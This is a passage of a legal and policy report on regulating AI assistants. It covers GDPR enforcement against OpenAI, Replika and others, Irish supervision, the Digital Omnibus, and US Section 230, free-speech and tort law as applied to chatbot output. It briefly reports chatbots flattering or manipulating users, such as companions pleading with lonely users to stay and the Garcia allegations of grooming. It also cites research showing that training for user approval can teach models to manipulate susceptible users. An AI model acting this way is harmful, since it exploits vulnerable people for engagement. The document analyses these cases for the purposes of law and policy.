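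According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), OpenAI had 72 hours from March 20, 2023, to report a data breach, so the deadline passed on March 23, a day before its Irish subsidiary existed. It is hard to see why an Irish regulator should be responsible for OpenAI's failure to report the breach.

The criticism is weaker for training and for the privacy policy. If OpenAI's practices continued after February 2024, Ireland can investigate them from that date, and possibly from the start. Only a company whose violations had ended would escape entirely. The court also had a reason to want a simple rule, because disputes over when a violation ended could lead two authorities to claim the same case. But the rule is of little use to the people whose data was involved if it leaves no authority able to decide their case.

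Christakis and Monga worry that other companies could copy the sequence. About a dozen authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no establishment in the EU. If it opened a genuine office in one member state and had it recognized a month before a fine, the Rome court's reasoning would cancel that fine and move all the other pending cases. Regulators could reduce this risk by reaching final decisions sooner. They could also still impose an emergency ban like the one in March 2023, because the court listed urgent provisional measures among the exceptions to the one-stop-shop. However, the GDPR limits such measures to three months when another country's authority is in the lead.

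A single judge issued the ruling at first instance. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question. When PPC Land reported on the ruling, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation.

### Whether it was the only fine

Christakis called the OpenAI decision the only final GDPR enforcement action over the launch of generative AI to the public, and summed up the European record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". The Replika fine seems to contradict this, because the Garante's decision describes Replika as a generative AI system and the conduct it punished dates from February 2023, within the months Christakis meant.

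The claim is correct if it refers to the launch of ChatGPT, which is how Christakis uses it elsewhere in the article, but not if it covers all fines on generative AI. The Garante fined Luka for how it was running Replika, which had been available since 2017. No court has annulled that fine, so "zero survivors" is also wrong.

The Rome ruling does not automatically endanger that fine. Luka told the Garante that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, where employees helped make decisions about data. The Garante rejected this because Luka did not give the name or address of a Dutch company, and its own terms described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. Opening a European office now would not help Luka, because the Garante has already issued its final decision. But if Luka can prove in court that the Dutch establishment existed before April 2025, its fine could be overturned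 for the same reason as OpenAI's.

### What regulators obtained without a fine

Ireland's regulator is the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies, and its most visible results have come from negotiation and one court application. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. During the pause, the regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models, which the Board adopted that December. Meta resumed the plan in May 2025 and trained on the posts, but with clearer notices, a better way to object, and technical safeguards that included de-identifying data and filtering outputs. Christakis writes that these conditions "bore little resemblance to its original proposal".

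In August 2024, Ireland's data protection regulator applied urgently to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, xAI's assistant. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, no lead authority had used such powers over AI before. The case ended in September, after X agreed to permanently stop using posts it had processed between May 7 and August 1, 2024. The agreement did not settle whether X could train on other public posts, and the regulator opened a formal inquiry into that practice in April 2025.

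Italy took the hardest line against DeepSeek. In January 2025 the companies behind the assistant told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante responded by prohibiting them from processing the data of people in Italy. Christakis reported in March 2026 that the ban was still in place and effectively excluded DeepSeek from the Italian market. An order like this ends an assistant's influence on the people it cuts off, but it doesn't make the assistant safer for anyone else.

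### The Irish statement on private messages

The most recent change concerns agents, which are assistants that can connect to a person's other accounts and act there. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (December 4, 2026) announced that several companies had planned to train models on data extracted from private messages through such tools, but committed not to after talks with the regulator. The Commission considers training on private communications a violation of the GDPR and promises further action if necessary.

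A company's commitment not to train on any private messages protects people who never chose to use an agent, while an opt-out in the account holder's settings does not. When someone connects their email account, the agent can read what friends, relatives and doctors have written to them, and those people are unlikely to know.

The Commission's statement is only about training, however. An assistant connected to an inbox can still read a message about a divorce and draw on it in its next reply, if the company otherwise complies with the GDPR. Several companies also made commitments about health data and other sensitive categories, but talks on those are continuing. The Commission didn't name the companies, so users can't tell whether the commitments cover their assistant.

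### How Irish supervision works

The private-message commitments came out of what the Data Protection Commission calls supervision. Companies bring the Commission their plans, usually before launch, and it points out risks and recommends changes. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, the Commission's September 2026 report, describes the process as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries.

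Between 2021 and 2025 the Commission dealt with companies in this way over roughly 180 AI products and services. In its announcement of the report, the Data Protection Commission (2026) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X among the companies, as well as DeepSeek, which has no European establishment. Most of the contacts ended with recommendations. The 180 products and services include facial recognition, age checks and recommender systems, so not all of them are assistants.

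Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that transparency was an issue in 72 percent of decisions by the Data Protection Commission's supervision unit. The Commission told companies not to rely on notices that are hard to find or that describe features a person doesn't use. It also insisted that companies must tell people before processing starts, and that telling them afterward doesn't excuse a failure to do so. Its other focus was companies' reliance on legitimate interests to justify training.

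An advantage of supervision is that companies can change a product before launch, which costs much less than changing it afterward and means users never experience the rejected version. Meta's pause and the private-message commitments suggest that companies do give up plans under this pressure. It is harder to judge how often that happens, because the Commission is reporting on its own work and outsiders rarely learn what a company originally proposed. A recommendation also sets no precedent, so another company with the same idea can't look up a ruling and learn that it is unlawful.

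### Fines imposed and fines paid

Companies listen to a regulator partly because it could fine them, but Ireland has been slow to collect its fines. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the Data Protection Commission has fined companies of all kinds about €4.5 billion, of which they have paid barely €20 million, less than half of one percent. A court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable, and companies with large fines usually appeal.

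Many of the cases behind the unpaid fines are still in the courts, and the companies may eventually pay some of the money. But a fine paid six or seven years after the conduct deters less than the headline amount suggests, especially in an industry where products change every few months. The privacy organization noyb regards the record as proof that Ireland has in practice not enforced the GDPR against large American technology companies. It also objected when Ireland appointed a commissioner who had spent nearly eight years at Meta.

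Courts elsewhere have also canceled fines for procedural reasons. Days before the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over targeted advertising. The court largely agreed that Amazon had violated the GDPR, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed whether the company was at fault. According to PPC Land, only 1.3 percent of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine.

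Orders that take effect immediately have changed AI assistants more than fines have. The Garante's ban on ChatGPT led to changes within weeks. The Garante issued its fine 19 months after the ban, and the court annulled the fine 16 months later.

### Effects on what assistants do to their users

Nearly all the changes that regulators obtained concern privacy notices, age checks and training data. A working age check can keep a child away from a sexual companion chatbot entirely, which protects the child more than any change to its replies would. An opt-out from training gives people some control over how their words are used. But ChatGPT had the same manner with adults in Italy after the ban as before it, and neither the ban nor the annulled fine required OpenAI to make it less flattering or persuasive. Meta's output filters do affect replies, although they were probably meant to stop its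 models from revealing personal data.

Replika is the exception, to the extent that Luka's account is accurate. New users could no longer start a sexual conversation, and users could report replies they found inappropriate. These changes affect how the companion behaves toward users. Luka presented them to the Garante when it sought to have the block lifted, so the data protection order very likely contributed to them.

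But that influence was indirect. The Garante could stop Luka from processing data, which a chatbot must do to operate, so the regulator could make almost any reasonable safeguard a condition of resuming service. The formal violations it later found concerned legal bases, notices and age checks. It made no finding that Replika manipulated adults or made them dependent. Luka could still sell a lonely user a romantic companion that pleads with them to stay, and this would not contradict the decision's findings.

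The investigation into Replika's training could go further and affect how the companion behaves. Luka told the Garante that it improved its model with short extracts from conversations, users' reactions such as "love" or "meaningless", and their reports of feeling happy, neutral or sad after a session. In experiments with simulated users, Williams and Carroll found that training a model to earn approval can teach it to manipulate susceptible users. If the Garante decided that Luka had no legal basis for using these signals, it could interrupt this training.

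Luka argues in its defense that it removes names and other identifiers and shuffles the extracts, so the training data no longer relates to anyone. Removing identifiers still needs a legal basis, because it is itself a use of personal data. But if the resulting data is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it, and Luka could go on training its companion to make users love it. The Garante has not announced an outcome.

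Regulators have also left the GDPR's fairness requirement largely unexplored in these cases. Article 5(1)(a) requires companies to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. An authority could argue that an assistant uses data unfairly if it draws on a stored confession of loneliness to keep someone from logging off. That argument would address manipulation much more directly than a finding about a privacy policy. The authority would still have to show that personal data played a part in the manipulation.

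### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon make some of these cases harder to bring by amending the GDPR. The amendments are part of the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Another part of the package, which delays deadlines in the EU's AI Act, has been in force since July 2026, but the GDPR amendments are still a proposal. The member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and must now negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission.

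The main change for AI described in KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) is a new Article 88 bis in the GDPR. It would state that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Many providers already rely on this basis for training, but its use is legally contested.

Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that people would keep the right to object. The member states want to keep the current definition of personal data and add new rules on pseudonymization, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes. They also want guidance from the European Data Protection Board on how to do it. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the joint position. Rudl reports that Germany objected partly because of the package's cookie rules, whose effects it had wanted the Commission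 to assess first.

The privacy group noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies and warns of "massive loopholes". Supporters could answer that the legitimate-interest test still requires a company to weigh its interest against people's rights. The amendment would not excuse a missing privacy notice or age check, so regulators could still make most of the findings they made against Luka and OpenAI. But they would find it much harder to argue that training without consent is unlawful in principle.

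The word "operate" may matter more for personalization. A provider could cite the new article when its assistant uses stored information to adapt answers, as well as when training a model. Google, which already relies on legitimate interests for some of Gemini's personalization, would have a stronger legal case for doing so. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the text could still change in the negotiations that follow.

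## What do Section 230 and free-speech law allow each approach to do?

The Garante could make filters on Replika's replies a condition of its return to Italy. An American lawmaker who wanted the same result would face two obstacles that Italy doesn't have. Section 230 blocks many lawsuits over content that came from someone else, and the First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech, including laws that let people sue over it. Data rules mostly avoid Section 230 but may still violate the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court has already struck down a restriction on the use of data on the grounds that it restricted speech.

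### The text of Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, mainly with websites that carry other people's posts in mind. Subsection (c)(1) forbids courts to treat an online service "as the publisher or speaker of any information" that comes from "another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online.

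If someone posts a lie about a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the person who wrote it, but not Meta. If Meta helped write the lie, both are information content providers, and Meta loses its Section 230 protection.

The words "in part" are hard to apply because almost every website does something to its users' posts, even if it only ranks them. Courts therefore ask whether the company contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this test to a site for finding roommates. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. It lost protection for those questions because they contributed to the alleged housing discrimination. It kept protection for what users wrote in a blank comments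 box, which the court regarded as a neutral tool.

### A quotation, a summary and a piece of advice

Suppose the woman with the eating disorder asks her assistant whether a week without food would hurt her, and it copies, word for word, a wellness site's paragraph claiming that anyone can fast safely for a week. The site's author supplied that information, so the assistant's provider has a good claim to immunity under Section 230. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham Law School says in Nolan (2025), *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, that immunity often survives when AI pulls quotes and snippets as a search engine does. Immunity would not cover a quotation the model made up, since nobody else wrote it, or a sentence the assistant added to recommend the fast.

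Whether Section 230 protects a summary is a harder question. Suppose an article warned people with a history of eating disorders never to fast, and the assistant's summary left the warning out. The *Roommates.com* court explained that an editor who trims a post for length keeps the protection, but one who deletes the word "not" from "did not steal the artwork" is responsible for the libel because the edit created it. By that reasoning, the provider would probably be responsible for omitting the warning. It would have a better defense if the article itself was dangerous and the summary reported it accurately.

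The provider can also argue that the statute covers it because the definition of covered services includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a summary is a kind of digest. But this only establishes that the provider may claim protection, and the information must still come from someone else.

A German court has ruled on a similar summary, although German law has no equivalent of Section 230. According to Techdirt's *liability* archive, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely connected two publishers with scams and subscription traps. None of the linked sources made that connection. The Regional Court of Munich treated the overview as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction. An American judge would probably also ask whether the false claim appeared in the sources.

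Now suppose the woman writes that she has been "good" today, and the assistant replies that she should be proud and could skip dinner too. It is hard to identify another provider of that reply. She wrote the prompt but not the advice, and none of the millions of people who wrote the training data wrote this sentence. Section 230 therefore offers the weakest protection for answers the assistant composes for one particular person, which are the answers that matter most in cases of manipulation and harmful personalization.

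### Arguments for and against immunity

Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it doesn't cover ChatGPT's own output. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* quotes him as saying that a protected company "must not have contributed to the creation or development" of the content. Cox's opinion, given decades after the law passed, doesn't bind judges, but it closely follows the statute's text.

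In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, Carson (2026) argued to a Senate committee from the text of Section 230 that an AI company is responsible "in significant measure" for its model's output, because it chooses the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets the parameters under which it runs. Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would still protect a platform that merely hosts a post its user wrote with an AI tool. But Carson warned that courts haven't always kept to the statute's plain text. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an appeals court held that a platform kept its immunity even after it was told about specific harmful posts, and later courts extended the protection further.

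The argument for immunity rests on the user's role in prompting the output. The law professor Jess Miers told Reason that it is hard to justify liability when a user deliberately gets around a provider's reasonable safeguards to produce a libel. That seems right, but it concerns fault. A court can reject a libel claim because the provider was careful, without deciding that the provider had no part in creating the words. Miers, too, regards providers as at least partial creators and would like a new immunity written for generative AI.

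American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* sets out the argument that developers provide only a neutral tool, since other people supply the training data and the user supplies the prompt. This argument is less convincing because providers also shape how their models talk, for example by training them to be warm or persuasive. In the British persuasion experiments, post-training alone made one version of GPT-4o more persuasive than another.

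The argument from cost is stronger. Some companies, especially small ones, might withdraw useful products because they can't afford the legal risk, and others might make their assistants refuse any question about health. Section 230 helps small companies largely by ending weak cases early. The Ninth Circuit recently reduced that benefit in *California v. Meta*, when it did not let Meta appeal immediately after a lower court denied it protection (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). Mike Masnick, a longtime defender of the statute, complains in Techdirt's *section 230* archive that the court turned an immunity from lawsuits into a mere defense against liability. A company can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a case at the start, but if the judge refuses, it may have to go through the whole lawsuit before it can appeal the Section 230 ruling.

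The law professor Eugene Volokh counters that immunity for an assistant's provider could leave a libel victim with nobody to sue. When Section 230 protects Facebook, the victim can still sue the person who posted the libel, but an assistant's libel has no human author.

### Rulings on recommendations and AI-written ads

Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026), a law firm's survey, says courts had yet to settle the status of products that transform or summarize content. According to Nolan, Character.AI did not raise Section 230 in the lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. The most useful rulings concern recommendations and advertising tools.

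In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died. TikTok's "For You" page had shown the girl a user's video of a "Blackout Challenge". The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that Section 230 protects a service only from claims over third-party speech. It classed the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, so the mother's claims about the recommendation could go ahead.

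The court limited this reasoning by stressing that the girl hadn't asked for the video. It suggested that TikTok might look more like a mere store of other people's content if she had found the video by searching. An assistant's provider could argue that a reply to a prompt resembles a search result. That argument would be less plausible if the assistant brought up a stored memory without being asked.

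Critics dispute the reasoning in *Anderson*. Truth on the Market's *Between a TikTok and a Hard Place* (2024) objects that the Supreme Court decision the Third Circuit relied on never used the phrase "first-party speech" and concerned the curation of other people's speech. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, agrees with the result insofar as the claims concern TikTok's own design, but doubts the court's reasoning. Other appeals courts have protected recommendation algorithms, in cases including *Force v. Facebook* (2019) and *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019). These objections and rulings are of little help to a provider whose assistant wrote the content it showed.

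In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued Meta over scam ads on Facebook that used his likeness. A federal trial court in California let the case proceed because Meta's tools had allegedly optimized how the ads looked. The court treated whether Meta had contributed enough to the ads to lose its Section 230 protection as a question of fact.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after clicking on fake ads alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool used AI to write some of the false statements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Judge Richard Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defense in March 2026. The tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' "inspiration", but the language was "still the creation of Meta". If other judges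 agree, Section 230 will not protect the provider of an assistant just because a user prompted the output.

Seeborg ruled for Meta on the same day in *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case about the same kind of scam. Those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. The results differed because Meta had allegedly helped write the lie in the other case, but had only distributed it in *Suddeth*.

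Seeborg still dismissed the *Bouck* investors' case on June 11, 2026, because a federal statute bars state-law claims like theirs about false statements that lead people to buy securities. The more firmly they attributed the false statements to Meta, the more clearly their case fell under that statute. Someone injured by an assistant wouldn't run into securities law but could face a similar difficulty, because arguing that the reply was the provider's own speech defeats a Section 230 defense and invites a First Amendment one.

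### Why Section 230 rarely blocks a data rule

If Maryland penalizes a provider for keeping health data that it didn't need, the state is holding the provider responsible for its own conduct, not treating it as the publisher or speaker of anything. The users' messages are information from "another" provider, but the violation is keeping them, whether or not anyone reads them. The same is true of penalties for training on chats without permission or passing them to an advertiser.

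Section 230 also has an exception for some privacy laws. Under subsection (e)(4), it does not limit the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which is the main federal wiretapping statute, or "any similar State law." People have used wiretapping laws to sue companies over chatbots that record conversations, and the exception gives them an additional argument if a company invokes Section 230.

A privacy claim can still conflict with Section 230 when it is really about publication. If the assistant quotes a blog post that reveals someone's diagnosis, and that person sues over the quotation, the claim treats the provider as a publisher of the blogger's words. A law that required an assistant to suppress such quotations might fail for the same reason, even if it were labeled a privacy law. The storage, inference and reuse of users' own data remain almost entirely outside Section 230.

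### Bills on Section 230 and state AI laws

Congress could amend Section 230 to settle whether it covers AI assistants, and senators have tried. The U.S. Senate's *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023), a bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have removed Section 230's protection for legal claims about generative AI. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* describes how Hawley tried to pass the bill on the Senate floor without a vote and Senator Ted Cruz objected.

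Later proposals go further:

- Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, it would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims. Modern Action's *AI LEAD Act* page lists it in the Senate Judiciary Committee with no vote scheduled.
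- The Sunset Section 230 Act, from December 2025, went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *Sunset Section 230 Act* page.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill would end Section 230 for everyone after two years. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reports that it would also make chatbot developers use reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users.

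None of these has become law. Bills still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

A federal override of state law could matter more, because tort law is mostly state law, and so are the American data rules and chatbot statutes described so far. A broad override could remove output liability and data rules together. A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws failed in the Senate by 99 votes to 1 in 2025, according to ML Strategies' *AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that called for a national framework to replace those laws. The order's proposal for legislation exempts state laws on child safety, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*. An override on those terms could remove a chatbot law that protects lonely adults while leaving one for minors in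 place.

An executive order can't repeal a state statute. The legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026 didn't change any law either, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). The administration can still sue. When xAI challenged Colorado's AI Act in April 2026, the Justice Department joined the case against the state. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, reports that Colorado agreed that same day to pause enforcement and that the court blocked enforcement three days later. The act mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so the case offers little guidance on assistants. But it showed other states that they might have to defend an AI law against the federal government.

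Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower draft in June 2026. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This clause could restrict data rules more than liability, because a state ban on training with children's chats plainly concerns development, while a negligence claim over an assistant's reply concerns a finished product. A general privacy statute might escape preemption because it doesn't target AI.

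Senators have been drafting their own version. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would override state AI laws and create a duty of care focused on catastrophic risks, but that nobody had published a text by mid-September. A duty to prevent biological attacks would not protect someone whose companion app exploits their loneliness. Carson argued in the March testimony that Congress should not take away state tort and consumer law before it has something to replace them.

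ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were passing more AI rules six months after the president's order. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members of the next Congress to want heavier regulation, but any bill would also need to survive a presidential veto.

### Free speech and liability for answers

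The First Amendment would still apply even if Congress repealed Section 230. A law that regulates speech based on its content usually survives only if the government proves that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny. Laws that regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally face an easier test.

The Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that a damages award counts as a government restriction because a court orders the payment. The government can still punish some speech, including libel, fraud and incitement to imminent violence, but it can't easily add to that list. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, even though the state argued that the games harmed them. A law that forbade assistants to encourage extreme dieting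 would probably face the same objection, and so might a jury's verdict based only on what an assistant said about food.

All of this assumes that an assistant's output is speech. A Florida judge declined to accept that at an early stage of the Garcia case against Character.AI. If the output isn't speech, legislators could regulate it almost as freely as they regulate car brakes, and data rules would lose most of their supposed advantage.

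### When a limit on data is a limit on speech

Supporters of data rules have to deal with the case *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). American pharmacies sold data companies records of which drugs each doctor prescribed. The data companies supplied the records to drug manufacturers, whose sales representatives used them to tailor their pitches to doctors. Vermont thought these pitches led doctors to prescribe too many expensive brand-name drugs. Its law prohibited pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and manufacturers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented.

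The law resembled a data rule for assistants quite closely, because Vermont wanted to weaken personalized persuasion and did so by limiting the use of personal data. The Supreme Court struck it down 6–3. Writing for the Court, Justice Anthony Kennedy pointed out that Vermont still let researchers and others use the same data, including people who would urge doctors to choose cheaper generic drugs. The state had therefore disfavored particular speakers with a particular message. Kennedy wrote that a state may not burden speech because it "finds expression too persuasive".

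Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, considered the law an ordinary commercial regulation. Governments constantly restrict what businesses do with information they hold, and Breyer feared that judges would start to second-guess all such restrictions. Law professors are similarly divided. Jane Bambauer argued in *Is Data Speech?* (2014) that gathering information deserves First Amendment protection because it produces knowledge. Neil Richards responded to this view in *Why Data Privacy Law Is (Mostly) Constitutional* (2015) and read *Sorrell* as a decision against a badly drafted and discriminatory statute.

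Richards's reading fits the opinion better. Kennedy suggested that Vermont could have protected privacy by allowing disclosure in only a few well-justified circumstances, and cited the federal health privacy statute as an example. A stricter law might therefore have survived. A rule that prohibits nearly every secondary use of a chat has the neutral purpose of keeping it confidential, while a rule that prohibits only advertising leaves the chat open to everyone else and looks hostile to advertisers. Utah's ban on using what people tell a mental health chatbot to tailor ads could face this objection, though Utah would have a stronger case than Vermont did, because its law protects what a vulnerable person said in confidence and Vermont's protected doctors' prescribing habits.

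Vermont also never argued that the sales pitches were false or misleading. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so a state would have a stronger case for prohibiting a companion app from using stored confessions to deceive a user into buying something. But the state would then have to prove deception, which involves much of the same difficulty as regulating answers.

A data rule is easier to defend when it lets users consent to the use of their data. Two years before *Sorrell*, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a rule requiring telephone companies to get customers' permission before sharing their calling records with marketing partners. Because the customer decides, the government isn't choosing which messages people may hear. Consent also answers a user's complaint that a data rule makes their assistant's replies worse, since the user can turn the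 assistant's memory back on.

### Curation and the children's design code

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged both laws. One lower court blocked most of Florida's law, while another allowed Texas's. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because neither court had examined the full range of each law's applications. But it also explained that a company engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's speech according to its own standards.

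The Court left open the status of feeds that respond only to users' behavior and give them whatever they seem to want. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing separately, questioned whether a company expresses anything when it hands its decisions to an AI tool. These reservations imply that a provider that lets its assistant learn whatever keeps people talking has a weaker claim that the replies express its own views than one that writes detailed principles for the assistant's character. The more manipulative product might therefore receive less protection.

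The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak?* describes the Third Circuit's decision in *Anderson* as making First Amendment protection and Section 230 immunity inversely related, since a company that calls a recommendation its own speech gives up immunity for it. A data rule doesn't force a provider to choose between the two protections, because it applies regardless of who is speaking.

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act (2022) was a more direct test of data rules. It covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use. By default, those services may not profile children, collect unnecessary data, or reuse data for a new purpose. These limits resemble the GDPR's principles of minimization and purpose limitation. The act also required companies to assess whether their products could expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce that risk.

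NetChoice sued before the act took effect, and a federal judge blocked all of it in 2023. Relying on *Sorrell*, the judge treated the limits on collecting and using data as limits on speech. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the block only on the assessments. The court thought that requiring companies to give opinions on which content harms children, and then act on those opinions, would make them censors for the state. It lifted the block on the data provisions because the judge had not done the analysis of their applications that *Moody* requires.

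In March 2025 the judge blocked the whole act again, this time because of its scope, and California appealed. The act covers only services that children are likely to use, and identifying those services requires looking at their content, so the judge considered every provision content-based. By that reasoning, even a plain security requirement is suspect in such a statute. A general privacy law that applies to all users avoids the problem.

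Another California law, SB 976, did better in court. It restricts feeds that are personalized with a minor's data unless a parent agrees. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to block that restriction because NetChoice had not shown that such feeds are generally expressive. The court did block a provision about hiding the number of "likes" on posts because it considered the provision content-based. The feed restriction regulates personalization through the data behind it, so the ruling is probably the most encouraging precedent for anyone who wants to restrict an assistant's memory.

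### Which data rules look neutral

These cases provide a rough way to sort the data rules a state might write for assistants. No court has ruled on most of those rules.

| Rule | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Delete all chats after 30 days unless the user chooses to keep them | Neutral, because it applies whatever the chat contains |
| Use chats only to provide the service the user requested | Neutral, and close to the kind of confidentiality rule *Sorrell* approved of |
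| Get consent before training on chats | Probably neutral, though providers may argue that training is part of creating speech |
| Never use chats to select ads | Doubtful if the provider may reuse them for everything else |
| Get consent before labeling a user's mood or personality | Uncertain, because an inference is new information |
| Never use memories to encourage unhealthy beliefs | An attempt to control what the assistant says |
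| Assess whether personalized replies contain harmful content | Close to the assessments the Ninth Circuit blocked |

The rule on labeling has some support from a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law, which requires consent before a company turns someone's face into a digital template. When sued under that law, Clearview AI, which had built a facial recognition database from billions of online photos, argued that analyzing public photos was protected speech. In 2021 a state trial judge let the case go forward, reasoning that the consent requirement burdened speech only incidentally. A label such as "lonely" is closer to an opinion than a face template is, so a court might be less willing to treat creating it as conduct rather than speech.

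The duty of loyalty that Richards and Hartzog proposed could regulate both data practices and output content. Barring a provider from selling a user's secrets would resemble a doctor's duty of confidentiality, as Balkin intended. But if the duty also required an assistant's replies to serve the user's best interests, a judge would have to decide which replies do, making it a vaguely worded rule about content.

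The reasons legislators give for a law also matter. Vermont's legislature wrote in its statute that drug marketing was too influential, and the Supreme Court used those findings against the state. A legislature has a good chance of defending a retention limit if it presents the limit as a protection for private conversations, but if it says it wants to make assistants less persuasive, that statement will be the provider's best evidence against the law.

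## What must an injured user prove, and how have lawsuits changed assistants?

A user who overcomes defenses based on Section 230 and the First Amendment must still prove an ordinary tort case. The user must show that the provider owed them a duty of care or supplied something that legally counts as a product. They must also show that the provider was careless or the product defective, that this caused an injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, plaintiffs in chatbot cases typically combine product liability and negligence claims. Negligence depends on the company's conduct, but a careful company can still lose under strict liability if its product was defective.

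Courts developed these rules mostly for sudden accidents, such as a brake failure. They are harder to apply when an assistant persuades someone over months.

### Product status and duty

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida in October 2024, eight months after her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent about ten months talking to characters on Character.AI, especially one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia (2025) told senators that he spent his last months "being manipulated and sexually groomed by chatbots". She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had rehired them. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment, according to Tech Policy Press's litigation tracker.

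The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, partly because it considered its app a service and not a product. American courts have usually refused to apply product liability to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and the Ninth Circuit held that the book's content was not a product.

On May 21, 2025, Conway let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in it. Garcia could therefore sue over missing age checks, for example. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) explains that Conway also found it plausible that the defendants owed a duty of care, because the risks of human-like AI were foreseeable.

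Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Judge Conway let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech. The free-speech group FIRE criticizes her analysis as cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

At this stage of the case, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim, so Garcia had not yet proved anything. In *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, Tran (2026) therefore overstates the ruling by writing that the court resolved the matter cleanly as a design defect.

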